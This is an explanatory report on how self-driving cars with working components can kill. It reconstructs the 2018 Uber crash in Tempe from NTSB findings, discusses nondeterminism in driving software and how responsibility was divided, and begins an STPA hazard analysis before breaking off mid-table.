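# Self-driving car deaths: how a deterministic system causes harm on real roads

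## How self-driving cars work and how they can harm without intent

In a self-driving car, software steers, accelerates and brakes in place of a human driver. Engineers call the hardware and software an automated driving system (ADS) if they do the whole driving task within set conditions and, once deployed, need nobody to watch the road. Far more cars have driver assistance, which also steers, accelerates and brakes but needs a human driver to supervise it at all times. Cars of both kinds have killed people since 2016, in some cases with every component in working order.

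In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reports no sensor or system failure during the trip and no mechanical defect that could have affected the car's performance. The NTSB named the human operator's inattention as the probable cause. The software ran as its engineers had built it to run, so its part in the death must have come from its design and the situation on the road.

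### From laser pulse to brake command

Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, has a typical layout. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists its main modules: localisation works out where the car is, perception detects traffic lights and other road users, prediction estimates where those road users will move, planning computes a trajectory, and control turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking.

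Uber's test car followed the same order. Its lidar, which measures distance by timing the reflection of laser pulses, reached over 100 metres in every direction. Eight radars reached up to 180 metres in narrow cones, and eleven cameras covered the full circle around the car. The software checked the car's position by comparing the readings with a detailed map, which Uber had recorded by driving the route manually. It also grouped the readings into objects and labelled each one as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other".

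The software's predictions depended heavily on how it classified objects. According to the NTSB, it predicted an object's path from its recent track and the typical goal of its class. For instance, it generally assigned a "vehicle" in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. If a predicted path crossed the car's own, the software changed the motion plan, usually by adjusting speed or heading gently. In an emergency it could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), about 0.7 g.

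Each module works only with what the earlier ones pass on. The planner receives a pedestrian as a label, a position and a predicted path. If those are wrong, it can work exactly as designed and still produce a trajectory through a person. Some newer systems replace the separate modules with one network trained to turn sensor readings directly into steering and braking. This hides the labels, but the output still depends on what the network learned to tell apart.

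### Who has to watch the road

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the industry's standard vocabulary, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 0, a human does all the driving. Level 1 features control either the steering or the speed. Level 2 features control both while the driver supervises. In this report, "driver assistance" means Level 2. Features at Level 3 and above are called automated driving systems (ADS) because they perform the entire driving task.

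A Level 3 system needs a human ready to take over. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of a feature for slow, dense traffic on divided highways, which alerts the driver to take over when the traffic clears. When a Level 4 system cannot or should not continue, it must bring the car to a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable, stopped state, without relying on a human. How safe that state is depends on where the car stops. Level 5 would be Level 4 without limits on place or conditions.

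The levels describe features, not vehicles, as Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* points out, so a car is an ordinary car while its driver has the Level 2 feature switched off. Warnings and emergency braking fall outside the levels when they only back up a human driver. For Levels 3 to 5, however, SAE International counts avoiding crashes as part of the system's job. A driverless taxi that does not brake for a person has therefore failed at its task, whereas the driver of a Level 2 car is still responsible for braking.

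Uber's car does not fit neatly into one level of automation. Uber was developing it toward Level 4, and its engineers designed the software to drive a fixed route unaided. But the operator behind the wheel had the duties of a Level 2 driver, with orders to keep her hands hovering over the wheel and to step in during emergencies.

| Car | Who watches the road | What must happen when the software cannot cope |
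|---|---|---|
| Driver-assistance car (Level 2) | The driver, at all times | The driver notices and takes over |
| Supervised test car (ADS under development) | A paid operator, at all times | The operator notices and takes over |
| Driverless taxi (Level 4) | Nobody in the car | The ADS brings the car to a minimal risk condition |

An ADS also has an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its developers designed it. Uber's covered premapped routes, among them an 11.2-mile loop that included downtown Tempe, at up to 45 mph, by day or night, in any weather except heavy rain or snow. Operators could not switch the system on away from a mapped route, but they had to observe the weather limits themselves. Because none of these limits concerned what people do on the road, a person crossing between intersections was well inside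 the domain.

### What determinism guarantees

A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input and internal state, whether or not that output is good. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, define determinism in driving simulators in nearly the same way, as always producing the same result from the same starting conditions and history of events.

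A toy rule makes this concrete:

*Brake if, and only if, an object has the label "pedestrian" and its predicted path enters the lane.*

In a town where people cross only at crosswalks, a car with this rule can rely on software that predicts that anyone waiting at a crosswalk will cross. When someone steps up to the kerb there, both conditions hold and the car brakes every time. On a road where people also cross between intersections, the same rule can kill. If a woman walks out pushing a bicycle and the software labels her "other", the first condition fails. If it labels her correctly but predicts that she won't cross because there is no crosswalk, the second fails. Either way the car does not brake, and because the rule is deterministic, it will fail the same way each time this happens.

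Uber's software was far more complex but had the same weakness. It treated objects labelled "other" as static. It assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it might still use their speed to predict that they would cross if it kept detecting them and labelling them as pedestrians.

Two consequences follow for testing. Repeating a passed test on a deterministic system adds no information about inputs outside the test, so a perfect record at crosswalks is worth very little on the other road. And copies of the software share their mistakes. The rest of Uber's fleet of the same Volvo model ran the same system as the car that crashed, so any of those cars would have carried the same weakness down the same street. (The happier side of this is that one correction repairs every car.)

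### Repeatable only up to a point

Real driving systems meet the definition of determinism only approximately. The simplest reason is that a car on the road never receives the same input twice. The light changes or a laser pulse returns slightly weaker, and a score that was just above a threshold on one pass can fall just below it on the next. Even a perfectly deterministic program will then brake on one pass and not on the other.

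The computing also adds variation. Perception relies heavily on neural networks, whose numerical weights come from training and then stay fixed. In theory, a network therefore gives the same label whenever it receives the same image. But computers round after every addition, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Chance and colleagues argue that rounding alone doesn't make results unrepeatable, since an unchanged program on unchanged hardware makes the same error each time. Results can vary when the order changes, and graphics processors can change it because they split long sums among many parallel units.

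How often they do so depends on the routine. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) distinguishes routines that fix the order in advance from "atomic" ones, whose order depends on the chip's scheduler and varies from run to run. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), which covers language models, adds that one device will typically repeat its own results, while two generations of chip may give different ones. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, note that deep-learning systems have sometimes proved extremely sensitive to such differences. This work is about computing in general, not cars, and an error in the sixteenth digit can change a label only when the score is already very close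 to the cutoff between labels.

Timing is probably the larger source. The modules of a driving system run at their own pace and exchange messages, often through a software layer called ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2). Teper, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca*, describe a simple case in which one module sends data to two others, and both report to a fourth. Which report arrives first depends on computing times and network delays, whatever the developers intended. When they ran a reference version of Autoware, another open-source driving system, the order of execution and the end-to-end delay both differed between runs. Ordering events by a logical timestamp instead of the clock made the order constant, but their method supports only a subset of ROS 2's features.

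The problem also occurs outside research software. *Achieving Determinism in Adaptive AUTOSAR* (2019) found an undefined order of message processing in a platform the car industry created for safety-critical use. Computing time also varies with the scene, as *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) notes, so a crowded street can change the software's timing as well as its input.

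Huai and colleagues measured how this affects crashes. They ran 6,158 simulated scenarios on Apollo, of which 658 ended in a collision, and repeated each nine times. Each rerun reproduced between 564 and 598 of the collisions, but only 471, or 72 percent, recurred in all nine. The planning module was deterministic and produced the same trajectory from the same input, but the messages that had reached it when it began to compute varied between runs. In one scene, the car stopped safely behind a waiting vehicle in 16 of 20 runs, but in the other four it could turn across that vehicle and hit it.

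Part of the variation in such experiments comes from the test setup. Chance and colleagues repeated six scenes 1,000 times each in CARLA, a simulator built on a game engine, and found that paths deviated from their mean by up to 59 centimetres. When they discarded everything after a collision and every run on a heavily loaded computer, the deviation stayed under one centimetre. For *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran each scenario ten times and got inconsistent verdicts in 96 of 220 scenarios on CARLA, against 3 of 1,000 on MetaDrive, a simpler simulator. They traced most of the divergence to how the simulators set up a scene and little to the driving software.

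These figures should not be applied directly to cars on the road, because a physical car has no game engine, though it does have noisy sensors and messages that arrive late. The results still matter for testing. In a preliminary trial by Chance and colleagues, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost exactly and three deviated by about ten centimetres or more. At that rate, a series of 100 runs has roughly a 74 percent chance of showing no such deviation. An approximately deterministic system can still fail because of a bad rule, and some of its failures are intermittent and therefore harder to find.

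### Harm without agency

None of this variation is a choice by the car. Agency here means having aims of one's own and acting to achieve them. The toy rule has no aims, only two tests and a brake command. A two-tonne car moving at 20 metres per second will kill a person in its way unless something stops it, and on some roads the rule's conditions are not met, so the car does not brake.

There is a decent objection to this. A planning module does more than apply a fixed rule. Huai and colleagues describe its task as computing "the optimal driving trajectory", and optimal has to mean optimal by some measure. In simplified form, a planner might compare candidate trajectories by a cost such as

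cost = w₁ × delay + w₂ × discomfort + w₃ × collision risk

and select the cheapest, with engineers choosing the weights w. It ranks possible futures and picks one. If that is not having a goal, the objector may say, it is hard to see what is missing.

It seems right to say that a self-driving car has intent in a thin sense, but that may not explain a death it causes. Suppose the prediction module marks a person at the roadside as a static object outside the lane. The collision penalty for driving straight on is then close to zero, and the planner chooses that trajectory because it has the lowest total penalty. The calculation would come out the same if the roadside were empty. If the car then kills the person, the death was neither a goal of the calculation nor a harm accepted for the sake of some benefit.

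The thin sense is useful in a different kind of case. If engineers set w₃ too low relative to w₂, the planner will choose a smoother ride even when it is dangerous, and the cause lies in the cost function. Even then, engineers would fix the problem by changing a number. Uber's engineers did use the word "goal", but for the software's assumption about where another road user was heading, given the class of object it had been assigned.

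### Dangerous with nothing broken

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers these hazards in two separate standards for cars. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a dead sensor or a programming error that makes a brake controller misbehave. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) deals with hazards in systems free of such faults. Its examples include a function that cannot correctly perceive its surroundings and algorithms that perform poorly when sensor input varies. The 2022 edition extended the scope to all levels of driving automation.

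ISO 21448 calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency and divides it into insufficiencies of specification and of performance. The toy rule can have either. The specification is insufficient if it omits people who cross between intersections. If it covers them but the classifier cannot recognise a person pushing a bicycle, the performance is insufficient. The insufficiency may remain in the software for years without consequence until a triggering condition, here the woman with the bicycle, turns it into a hazard. A hazard is a state of the system that, together with certain conditions around it, leads to harm. Hazard analysis is the systematic search for such states before deployment.

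ISO considers these problems especially relevant to machine learning, where the line between a fault and an insufficiency is less clear. A fault is a departure from what the designers specified, but nobody writes a full specification of what a pedestrian looks like. Developers instead train the network on examples. When the network then mislabels someone, there may be no faulty line of code and no document that the network violates.

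Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of a whole system in its setting, including the people who operate it and the organisation that runs it. Even a reliable component, one that meets its specification every time, cannot be safe on its own. The toy rule illustrates this, since moving it from one town to another makes the car deadly without changing anything inside it.

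Component tests are still useful. Huai and colleagues extracted individual planning steps from their simulated crashes and replayed them separately. These small tests reproduced the faulty trajectory for all 658 collisions, while rerunning the whole scene did not reproduce all of them. But the researchers knew which steps to extract because the complete system had already crashed in simulated traffic.

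### Speed and stopping distance

Speed is part of the setting too, and its effect is easy to calculate. The distance a car needs in order to stop is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. The term v·t is the distance covered at full speed during the delay. The term v²/(2a) is the braking distance: the car takes v/a seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2.

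This example uses 7 m/s² for a, the limit in Uber's software, and one second for t, the length of a pause that Uber's engineers built in before emergency braking to guard against false alarms. At 30 mph (13.4 m/s), the car travels 13 metres during the delay and 13 more while braking, for a total of 26. At 45 mph (20.1 m/s), it travels 20 metres and then 29, for a total of 49. Increasing the speed by half nearly doubles the total because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. After 26 metres, where the slower car has stopped, the faster car is still doing about 40 mph.

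The formula holds only if full braking begins at once. Uber also capped the rate of increase in braking at 5 m/s³, so the car took 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. At 45 mph, that adds more than 13 metres, for a total of about 63 metres.

All of this is well within the lidar's 100-metre range. If an obstacle is standing in the lane at that range, the software in a car going 45 mph has a little under two seconds, on top of the one-second pause, to settle on a label and a predicted path. At 30 mph it has nearly five seconds.

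## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, Uber's test car was travelling at 44 mph along North Mill Avenue in Tempe, on its second lap of the test route, when its radar first detected Elaine Herzberg, 49, crossing the road about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead. The software had 5.6 seconds to respond. Even with a one-second pause before braking and a slow build-up of braking force, the car needed only about 63 metres to stop, but it hit her at 39 mph.

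Herzberg was pushing her bicycle from the median towards the right-hand kerb. Her route crossed two left-turn lanes that were just beginning to form, then the left through lane, then the right lane, where the car was. According to the NTSB, the median had a brick pattern that looked like a path, but also four signs telling pedestrians not to cross there. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet north. Her blood contained methamphetamine at a level that strongly indicates impairment. Investigators could not tell whether she misjudged the car or assumed it would brake for her.

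### The last 5.6 seconds

NTSB investigators reconstructed the approach from the car's data. The first label in this table came from the radar and the rest from the lidar.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, beside the car |
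| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, whenever the software changed an object's label, it stopped using the object's earlier positions and predicted a path as if the object had just appeared. A single position gives neither speed nor direction, so after most label changes the software predicted that Herzberg would stay where she was. The radar had estimated her speed when it first detected her, but the software did not use that estimate 0.4 seconds later, when the lidar registered her as a new,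 unknown object.

Judging by the lane widths, the pedestrian covered about 9 metres in the 5.6 seconds, or 1.6 metres per second if she kept a steady pace. Extending a straight line through any two of her positions a second apart would have placed her in the right lane at about the time the car got there.

The lost history was probably not the whole problem, though. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact the label stayed "bicycle", so the software could collect positions for a full second while she moved well over a metre sideways. It still predicted a path straight up the left lane. It generally gave a bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane, and this assumption seems to have outweighed the track. (The NTSB cautions that the prediction drew on more factors than its table lists.)

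According to the NTSB, the system's design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. Uber knew that pedestrians jaywalked, and it trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies, some of which represented jaywalkers. Operators also told investigators that they had met jaywalkers while testing. By the time of the crash, Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software registered an unknown, stationary object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it to the right. At 1.2 seconds, the label changed back to "bicycle", the predicted path now lay fully in the car's lane, and steering around it was no longer possible. The software registered an emergency only at this point. The car had already slowed by a mile or two per hour, but only because it was planning to turn right at the next intersection.

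A fault in a sensor or in data recording would have disengaged the software and sounded an alert to the operator. The system did not count a label that changed every few tenths of a second as a fault, so the car kept driving and no alert sounded.

### The one-second pause

What happened next followed a rule that Uber had written for emergencies. An emergency was any situation in which preventing a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk above 5 m/s³, jerk being the rate at which the braking builds up. The rule then ran as follows:

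1. The software holds back its braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". It uses the time to check the hazard and look for another path, and the operator can take over. No alert sounds.
2. If the danger remains after that second and braking within the limits can still prevent a collision, the software brakes, up to the limits.
3. If braking within the limits cannot prevent a collision, the software sounds an alert and slows the car gradually. It does not brake hard merely to soften the impact.

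Under this logic, an emergency begins when the permitted braking is already too weak. A second later the car is closer and must brake even harder, unless the obstacle has moved away or the alarm was false. If a real person is still in the lane, the rule therefore leads almost inevitably to the third step.

In Tempe, the software suppressed braking from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact. It then sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, which may not have begun before the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

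Uber added the pause because it feared false alarms, and that fear was reasonable. Its records listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents with its test cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle had rear-ended the test car. The records do not show why, but a car that brakes hard for no reason is more likely to be hit from behind. The NTSB accepted that a brief pause may make technical sense in a system still under development.

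The limits on braking and jerk were part of what the NTSB describes as the system's limited automated capability in emergencies. They also kept any mistaken reaction mild. The rule against braking hard just to reduce the force of a crash is harder to defend, because at worst a person is hit at nearly full speed. The rule makes sense only if someone else is about to brake, and Uber had given that job to the operator.

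The system did not warn the operator, Vasquez, when the pause began, but an alert then might not have helped much because she would have had only 1.2 seconds to react. About 19 minutes earlier, in a less urgent situation, she had taken control three seconds after the system warned her that it was disengaging. A useful alert would have had to come before the pause, when the software was still predicting that Herzberg would stay out of the car's way.

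### How hard the car needed to brake

The recorded speeds allow a check on how much each of these choices mattered. Solved for the deceleration needed to stop within a distance d, the braking-distance formula becomes

a = v²/(2d)

The distances below are estimates from adding up the car's recorded speeds over the time to impact. The calculation assumes that full deceleration starts immediately and that the car must stop before the point where it hit Herzberg.

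| Braking begins (seconds before impact) | Speed (m/s) | Distance left (m) | Deceleration needed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 19.9 | 50 | 4.0 |
| 1.2 | 19.3 | 22 | 8.4 |
| 0.2 | 18.1 | 3.5 | 46 |

When the lidar first labelled Herzberg a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, firm but ordinary braking would have stopped the car in time. At 1.2 seconds, stopping in time required more than the software's limit of 7 m/s² but less than the 9 m/s² (0.92 g) that Tempe police determined the car could reach on that road. The car could still have stopped with less than two metres to spare, but by the end of the pause no car could have stopped in time.

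Because of the jerk limit, full permitted braking took 1.4 seconds to build up, but only 1.2 seconds were left when the software registered the emergency. Removing the pause alone would therefore not have helped much. If the car had started braking at 1.2 seconds within the old limits, it would still have hit Herzberg at roughly 30 to 35 mph, depending on how much of its existing deceleration counted towards the build-up. With the 20 m/s³ jerk limit that Uber adopted after the crash, and the same 7 m/s² ceiling on deceleration, it would have hit her at about 23 mph.

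If the software had begun braking 2.6 seconds before impact, however, the car would have stopped in about 42 of the 50 metres available, even with the old jerk limit. It could have started braking as late as about 2.2 seconds before impact and still stopped in time. The failure to predict Herzberg's path therefore did more harm than the emergency rule, though the rule removed most of what the car could still have done once the prediction had failed.

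### The emergency braking that Uber switched off

The Volvo had come from the factory with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that their systems were incompatible because the radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals. The brake module also had no way to prioritize commands if both systems tried to brake.

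After the crash, Volvo simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, with different walking speeds and crossing angles. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began to brake at 1.4 seconds. Even when the driver did not react, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The car could miss her without stopping, because slowing down delayed its arrival long enough for her to walk clear.

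These results are a best case. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at constant speed. The car was also travelling at 43 to 45 mph, while the NTSB gives 43 mph as the highest speed at which the system could avoid a collision with a pedestrian or reduce its severity. To hit her at below 10 mph, the car would have had to slow by more than 30 mph, but the NTSB puts the system's maximum speed reduction for a pedestrian at 28 mph.

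In an independent test, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course, using the same model of car at the same speed and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The factory system would therefore probably have at least reduced the force of the crash, and might have prevented it. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

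### The operator

The factory system was off and the software was holding back its own braking, so Vasquez was the only remaining protection. Video from inside the car shows that she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of Mill Avenue where the crash happened one lap later. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. Her final glance down began about six seconds before impact and ended about one second before it.

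An attentive driver would probably have had enough time to react. The radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision, as the car was leaving a curve. Drivers in a curve seldom look beyond their own lane, so the NTSB did not assume that a human would have noticed her then. It did conclude that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start braking. Darkness was less of an obstacle than the dashboard video suggests. Herzberg becomes visible in the video only two seconds before the collision, but four days later, under the same lighting, a police officer in the car could see a colleague standing in for her from 637 feet away.

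The NTSB described Vasquez's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the decline in a person's attention while supervising a system that usually works. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB cited research that found people detect failures less reliably when failures are rare. In a test programme, each improvement in the software therefore makes the human backup less reliable.

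Complacency does not fully explain Vasquez's inattention. The account on her personal phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and the NTSB called the 26.5-second look a clear example of deliberate distraction. Perhaps months of uneventful laps made it feel safe to break a rule she knew.

### The company

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, and the other sat in the passenger seat and noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made the notes easier to record, and gave both jobs to the driver. The company told the NTSB that this let it put more test cars on the road. But the driver now sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and nobody sat beside her who might notice if she used a phone.

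Uber could also have noticed Vasquez's phone use through the camera that pointed at the operator in each car, but supervisors rarely watched the videos, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash.

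Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also did that job. *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018* (Beene and Levin, 2019) reported that Uber instead promoted company-wide values such as "do the right thing". Uber replied that it had safety policies and procedures at the time, but no formal safety plan.

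Uber applied some of its written policies only sporadically. For example, it required drug tests before employment and after crashes, yet it never tested Vasquez, even after the collision. The NTSB did not think that drugs had affected her, but it saw the missing tests as a sign that Uber did not consistently follow its own rules.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also listed three contributing factors at Uber, which it traced to an inadequate safety culture: poor procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against complacency. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and weak oversight by the Arizona Department of Transportation. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test a self-driving car with an operator inside.

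In a concurring statement, the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, objected to calling the event an accident, arguing that everything about it was predictable except the exact time and place. That may go too far for the software's particular sequence of labels, but it seems right for the broader situation. Uber knew that people jaywalked and that operators used their phones, and it had chosen to limit the software's response in emergencies. Formal hazard analysis is meant to identify such combinations.

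### What Uber changed

Uber stopped its road tests the day after the crash and resumed them in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed the software in several ways:

- The software keeps an object's earlier positions when the label changes, and it can assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing between intersections.
- Action suppression is gone. The car brakes in an emergency even if it can only soften the impact, and the jerk limit is four times higher.
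- Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking stay on. Uber moved its own radars to another frequency, and worked with Volvo to settle which braking command takes priority.

None of these changes needed new sensors. Uber also went back to two people per car and installed cameras that sound a chime and notify a supervisor if the driver looks away for several seconds. It set up a separate safety department led by someone with long experience in the field.

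Uber then replayed the sensor data from the crash through the new software. According to the company, the software labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, when she was 88 metres away, and began to brake more than four seconds before impact. This is good evidence that the changes, together with others made in the same months, corrected the failure on Mill Avenue. It is much weaker evidence about other failures, because Uber's engineers knew about this crash when they changed the software.

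Uber reported that needless hard braking from false alarms, the original worry, had not increased since it removed the pause. But it was now testing at 25 mph or less, on a single mile of road. At 45 mph the software has less time to check what it has detected, so removing the pause might have caused more needless braking.

### Who answered for the death

The NTSB does not assign legal blame, so that decision was up to Arizona's prosecutors. The county attorney for Tempe had a conflict of interest because his office had worked with Uber, so the Yavapai County Attorney's Office (2019) reviewed the case instead. It found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part, as WAMC's *Uber not criminally liable in death of woman hit by self-driving car* (2019) reported. Fortune (2019) reported that the office wanted the police to investigate Vasquez further and that Uber had settled with Herzberg's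 family.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation. He argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee, so a crash was bound to happen. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez's only job was to watch the road.

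The outcome resembles a pattern that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described before the crash. In a paper first posted in 2016 and published as *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that when a complex automated system fails, responsibility may fall on a person who had limited control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator". *This morning's Observer column*, a newspaper piece on the idea, applies it to Uber's safety driver and to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

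Much of the Tempe case fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. Vasquez had no say in how the software labelled what it detected, its one-second pause, its failure to alert her when the emergency began, or the decision to remove her colleague. Uber relied on her for a task that, according to the NTSB, humans do very poorly. Only she faced a criminal penalty. *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*, the abstract of a 2016 talk, describes the reassurance people take from having a "human in the loop" who can always overrule the machine, and Uber's emergency rule depended on that reassurance.

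But Vasquez's case does not completely fit what Elish describes, because she did have the control that mattered most. She could end autonomous driving at any moment by touching the brake or turning the wheel. Nothing blocked her view, and she had enough time to react. She had at least three weeks of training, and Uber prohibited phone use and could fire operators for it. Someone who accepts a job as the last safeguard for strangers on the road owes them some attention, however dull the job becomes. An operator who had watched the road all evening and reacted half a second too late would be a much clearer example.

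Vasquez was negligent and seems to have been more than a scapegoat. The better complaint is about how responsibility was divided. Her negligence does not reduce Uber's, since the company needed a backup precisely for the moments when its software failed, and had good reason to expect that some operator would eventually look away. The NTSB found fault with both Vasquez and Uber, but only Vasquez was prosecuted. The decision not to prosecute Uber shows only that one office saw no basis for a criminal charge, not that the company did nothing wrong.

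According to NHPR, Vasquez's lawyers said that she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee, while the television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. But she had first told the NTSB that her own phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet, which recorded no input from her at the time. The streaming records prove that the show was playing, but not which screen she was looking at, and the camera inside the car did not capture the phone. If her lawyers were right, Uber's own messages distracted the one person it relied on to watch the road, which could shift some of the responsibility to Uber. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide between the two accounts.

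## A hazard analysis of the Tempe test car

Bruce Landsberg thought that everything about the Tempe crash was predictable except its exact time and place. One way to test that view is a hazard analysis of the test car, starting from facts Uber had before March 2018.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed, suits a car in which nothing broke. It assumes that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components that all work as specified. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the Mars Polar Lander as an example. The sensors on its legs produced false signals when the legs unfolded. This was expected, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements, so the software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

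The analyst first names the losses and hazards, then models who controls what, then looks for control actions that could be unsafe, and finally writes scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could happen.

### Losses and hazards

A loss is anything that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. Three are enough for the test car:

- L-1: death or injury of anyone in or near the car
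- L-2: damage to the car or other property
- L-3: loss of the test programme

The Tempe crash caused the third loss as well as the first. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days later, and Uber closed its Tempe operation in May 2018.

Two hazards can lead to all three losses:

- H-1: The car does not keep a safe distance from people, vehicles and objects.
- H-2: The car slows or swerves more abruptly than the traffic around it can allow for.

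In STPA, a state is a hazard only if the system's designers can do something about it. Elaine Herzberg's crossing was therefore part of the environment, not a hazard. An operator looking at a phone is a possible cause of hazard H-1.

A hazard can be restated as a safety constraint, in this case that the car must keep a safe distance. Leveson and Thomas add another kind of constraint for when the hazard occurs anyway. If the car comes too close to someone, something must detect this and reduce the harm. Uber's rule against braking only to soften an impact conflicts with that constraint, and an analyst could have noticed the conflict before looking at any other part of the software.

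### Who controls what

The next step is a map of control. Each controller gives commands to whatever is below it and receives feedback in return.

| Controller | Controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's managers | Operators, ADS | Training, rules, staffing, software limits | Cabin video, reports from colleagues, driving data |
| Operator | ADS, vehicle | Switch the ADS on or off, brake, steer | View of the road, tablet, alerts |
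| ADS | Vehicle | Brake, steer, accelerate | Lidar, radar, cameras |
| Volvo's emergency braking (off while the ADS drives) | Vehicle | Warn, brake | Volvo's own radar and camera |

Every controller acts on a representation of the thing it controls, which Leveson and Thomas call a process model. The operator's process model is a mental model, while the ADS's consists of labelled objects and their predicted paths.

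The map alone shows several weaknesses. The ADS could hold back its brakes without giving feedback to the operator, who was supposed to act in its place. The map also shows two controllers in conflict over the brakes, which Uber solved by removing one of them.

Uber's operators also had little supervision. According to the NTSB, the company's Tempe centre had 16 supervisors for 254 operators. Uber encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke the rules, but once it put only one person in each car, no colleague was there to see violations.

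### Unsafe control actions

A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may not give it, may give it when it should not, may give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or may stop it too soon or continue it too long. Each entry below lists the context that makes the action unsafe and the resulting hazard.

| Control action | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
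|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADS brakes | 1. A person is moving into the car's path (H-1) | 2. The lane is clear and another car is close behind (H-2) | 3. Braking starts when the distance left is already too short (H-1) | 4. Braking ends while a person is still in the path (H-1) |
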